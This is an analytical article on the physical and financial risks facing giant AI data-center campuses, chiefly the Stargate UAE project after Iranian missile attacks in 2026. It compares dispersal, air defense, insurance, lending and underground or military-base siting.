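War has changed the plans for at least one campus. In May 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest of its kind outside the United States. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. G42's subsidiary Khazna is building the first gigawatt, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman calls off Abu Dhabi visit* (2026) and Reuters.

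Iran began firing missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbors after the war started in February 2026, and hit Amazon's data centers in March. In April its armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video that showed its location on a map. The location hadn't been public, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed it to Reuters. The site is near an air base that hosts US troops. Iran has also targeted the base, and a weapon aimed at it could hit the campus by mistake.

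On September 11, Reuters reported that the UAE was revising the whole project, in an article carried as The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The original plan put all 5 gigawatts on ten square miles. Four sources said the project would now probably be a network of data centers across the country. Officials were also considering:

- building some of the data centers underground
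- putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains
- adding interceptors and jamming equipment against drones and missiles
- using blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling.

G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that its details were "subject to continuous review". This is broadly consistent with the sources, two of whom expected the first phase to go ahead at the original site with some added protection. The later phases are likely to move. Reuters couldn't establish how close the UAE was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule.

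OpenAI's commitment is less certain than the construction. On September 16, the Russian newswire ПРАЙМ's *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease and that the deal appeared to be on hold after the damage to other data centers in the region. OpenAI didn't respond to the Journal, but days earlier it had told Reuters it was making "good progress" on infrastructure in the UAE.

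The war may not be the only reason for the delay. *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, reports that OpenAI has also pulled back from other Stargate sites abroad, so the pause could be part of a wider retreat from foreign projects.

OpenAI has kept working with Abu Dhabi in other ways. On November 2 its chief executive, Sam Altman, attended the signing of four agreements there covering government, investment and energy (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). One project already uses OpenAI's models on GPUs inside the UAE to help officials check permit applications. But running a finished model for local users takes far less than a gigawatt of capacity, so these agreements are little evidence about the lease.

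OpenAI also has a financial reason to speak well of the campus. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in March. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that funds in the region are discussing a further round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A signed lease would be much better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than a friendly statement.

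The first 200 MW may open soon. Khazna said in September that it was on track to deliver this capacity in the fourth quarter. On November 18, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* listed no working capacity but projected 200 MW in December and the full gigawatt around January 2028. Its latest satellite image dates from November 2025, before the war, so the projection isn't independent evidence that construction is on schedule.

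### What dispersal would and wouldn't protect

Spreading the campus across the UAE would prevent an attack on one site from stopping all 5 gigawatts, although Iran could still reach every site. If the four later gigawatts were built at four separate sites, losing one of the five sites would remove a fifth of the capacity. Each site would still be larger than Abilene is now, and the first would stay at the location shown in Iran's video.

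Dispersal would also help the power grid. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. If other demand stayed the same, the 5-gigawatt campus would then account for a fifth of national demand. A fault that disconnected it all at once would remove a far larger share of demand than the roughly 4% that PJM lost in July 2026.

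Even if a campus were split across several sites, some causes of failure would affect all of them. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz delayed hardware deliveries, and a campus spread over five sites needs the same imported spares as one built on a single site.

Synchronized training can tolerate the distances between sites, because light takes about a millisecond to cover 200 kilometers of fiber and a training step lasts several seconds. The volume of data is a bigger problem. If two sites train a trillion-parameter model together and exchange 2 bytes per parameter at every step, each has to send the other 2 terabytes. Doing that in one second requires 16 terabits per second, 160 times the capacity of the 100-gigabit link that would be enough for hourly checkpoints. Modern fiber cables can carry this much, and methods such as Google's Decoupled DiLoCo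 need much less bandwidth. But if the software can't continue after losing any one site, a run across five sites is easier to interrupt than a run at one.

The larger cost of dispersal is probably duplication, since every site needs its own substation, spare transformers, guards and repair crews. Dispersal also makes air defense harder. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, writes that data centers can either have dedicated defenses around each cluster or rely on the national system that also protects cities and bases. He notes that defending a few points is usually easier than defending a country. Dispersal reduces that advantage because the same number of interceptors has to cover more points.

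Soliman considers it "eminently feasible" to defend data centers in the Gulf. According to the figures he cites, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones by May 6, and about 95% of them never hit anything. The other 403 did, so a campus would still need to be able to survive a hit.

Walls are comparatively cheap. Integrated Security Systems, a company that sells blast-proof panels, told Fattah and colleagues that features such as perimeter walls and protection for servers could add 5 to 7% to the cost of a data center. That would be $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion per gigawatt based on Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion, or $600 million to $840 million if the percentage applies only to the $12 billion that isn't servers and network equipment. The company has reason to make protection sound affordable, and these features don't include interceptors.

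### Do developers ignore risk or accept it?

In the United States, known hazards have rarely led developers to build a campus elsewhere. Meta committed to northeast Louisiana even though Hurricanes Laura and Ida had already wrecked transmission lines farther south. Vantage is building Stargate Frontier in Texas with a gas-fueled power plant, despite the state's gas and power failures in 2021.

Oracle and OpenAI dropped an expansion at Abilene in March 2026. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) attributes the decision to drawn-out talks over financing and to OpenAI's changing needs. Winter weather had disrupted cooling at the site shortly before the decision, but Meta later considered leasing the same land, which suggests that the weather hadn't made it unattractive.

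These choices could mean that developers ignore physical risk, or that they have weighed it and decided that delay would cost more. A rough calculation shows that the second explanation is at least plausible.

Excluding servers and network equipment, a one-gigawatt campus costs $12 billion. XDI's thresholds for high and low risk are expected damage of 1% and 0.2% a year. On $12 billion, the difference is $96 million a year, or about $1.9 billion over 20 years. The whole campus costs $23 million a day to own and run. If its computing is worth twice that, each day of delay loses $23 million in profit. The riskier site is then the better choice if it opens more than 12 weeks earlier.

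If storms damaged the servers at the same rate, the riskier site would need a head start of about nine months. Waits for a grid connection can be longer. But the result depends heavily on the value of the computing. If the computing were worth only what it costs, the developer would lose no money by waiting.

Developers' spending on protection is better evidence that they take the risk seriously. Abilene has a spare transformer in service, and Meta is paying for new transmission lines to Hyperion. A company that ignored physical risk would have little reason to pay for either, although both also help with ordinary breakdowns and growth.

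OpenAI's choices also suggest that it worries more about having an enemy within range than about concentrating its computing at one site. In August it took a 20-year lease on a 10-gigawatt campus in southern Ohio (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*), which is owned by SoftBank's SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The campus would be twice the size of the UAE's original plan. A month later, OpenAI reportedly still hadn't signed for one gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. Financing and politics also differ between the two sites, so the comparison is imperfect.

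Accepting the risk seems the better explanation where the hazard is familiar, as with hurricanes and winter storms, but it is less convincing for events outside local experience, such as London's 2022 heat wave.

### How insurers and lenders price a location

Insurance replaces some of a site's financial risk with a yearly premium. Property insurance pays to repair or replace damaged property, and business interruption insurance pays for income lost in the meantime. For natural hazards, insurers use catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible years of storms and floods and estimate the damage to a building at a given address.

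Insurers charge more than the average simulated loss. Suppose a $38 billion campus has an estimated 1-in-500 chance each year of a flood that destroys a tenth of it. The average loss is $7.6 million a year, but the insurer must be able to pay $3.8 billion in the year the flood comes. It charges for keeping that money available, so one enormous site can cost more to insure than many small ones with the same combined average loss. It may also charge more when the model's estimates are uncertain, as they are for the rural sites with short weather records that Zurich's Patrick McBride warns about.

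Insurers also limit how much they will cover at one location. Suppose that together they will cover up to $5 billion at any one site. Abilene's estimated value is $31.2 billion, so a total loss would leave more than $26 billion uninsured. But each of its eight buildings accounts for about $3.9 billion. If the owner can show that a fire can't spread between buildings, $5 billion is enough for the worst plausible fire. It wouldn't be enough for a flood that reached all eight. Spreading the buildings across several sites would help with floods, because each site could have its own $5 billion limit.

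Standard property policies exclude war because it can damage many insured sites in a week, and insurers stay solvent by covering many risks that are unlikely to produce losses together. An owner in the Gulf has to buy separate war cover, go without it, or persuade a government to carry the risk. After an attack, the price of new cover can rise sharply, even for sites that were not hit.

Terrorism is easier to insure in the United States, where federal law requires commercial insurers to offer cover and the government shares very large losses. Covert sabotage by a foreign state is harder to classify. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, which the US government blamed on Russia, insurers of the drug company Merck refused to pay because their policies excluded warlike acts. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023. A campus owner could face a similar dispute over a fire whose cause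 is uncertain, and might wait years for the money to rebuild.

Lenders usually require insurance, and they also want a tenant who will keep paying rent. A long lease like the one in Ohio therefore makes a campus easier to finance. Nvidia, which wants to sell the chips, is backing the financing of the first 5 gigawatts there and so takes on some of the lenders' risk.

This discipline is weaker in the UAE. Soliman explains that Gulf states often supply the capital themselves, so a project there can go ahead even when a bank might refuse to fund it. Foreign investors are more cautious. Jacopo Pichelli, who advises data center operators in the region, told Fattah and colleagues that some were continuing almost as before while others preferred to wait. Winston Ma, an AI investor and professor at New York University, warned that the projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers"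 without long-term commitments from Western companies.

### Foreign sites, mountains and military land

Soliman argues that the Gulf's advantages in capital, energy and geography have survived the war. The capital argument is the strongest, since state funds can wait decades for a return. The energy argument has weakened, at least for now. The Next Web reports that oil rose from about $72 a barrel to a peak of nearly $120, and that UAE consumers paid 30% more for gas in April.

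Proximity to users in South Asia is a reason to build moderate-sized inference sites in the Gulf, but it does little to justify putting a 5-gigawatt training campus there. A signal takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to South Asia and back, compared with 150 to 200 from the eastern United States. That difference matters for some services, but a chatbot may take several seconds to write an answer, and a training run has no users waiting for a response.

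Some American companies seem to be making commitments on that smaller scale. Amazon plans to provide up to 50 MW in Saudi Arabia by 2028, 0.5% of the capacity OpenAI leased in Ohio.

A foreign site also carries a political risk, because its owner may need permission from the US government to replace destroyed chips. The Trump administration eased this rule for G42 and some other companies in 2026, but a later administration could tighten it again. For a campus that mainly trains models, a domestic site out of range of most weapons seems safer, provided it can get power without waiting several years.

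Mines, bunkers and mountains protect servers well, and the United States, China and Europe all have data centers in them. Giant training campuses are difficult to put underground because of their size. The Abilene campus has about 37 hectares of floor space for 824 MW, so a one-gigawatt campus at the same density would need about 45 hectares. Fitting that on a single level would take a tunnel 20 meters wide and more than 22 kilometers long.

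The UAE's mountains are also in the north and northeast, closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is, so defenders there would have less warning of an attack. Storing the most sensitive data in the mountains, as is reportedly planned, makes more sense than moving all the training chips there. Military records take little space and power to store and may be irreplaceable, while a company can buy new chips.

Military land offers guards, fences and controlled airspace. In 2025 the US Air Force invited developers to lease land for data centers on several of its bases. Building on a base could protect a campus well against trespassers and hobbyists' drones, and the owner wouldn't have to persuade local police to train for the job. In a war, though, the base itself is a target, as the base beside Stargate UAE has been. An enemy may also think a commercial campus inside the fence is military, even if soldiers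 never use its computers. Building on a base therefore makes much more sense in the middle of the United States than within range of Iran.
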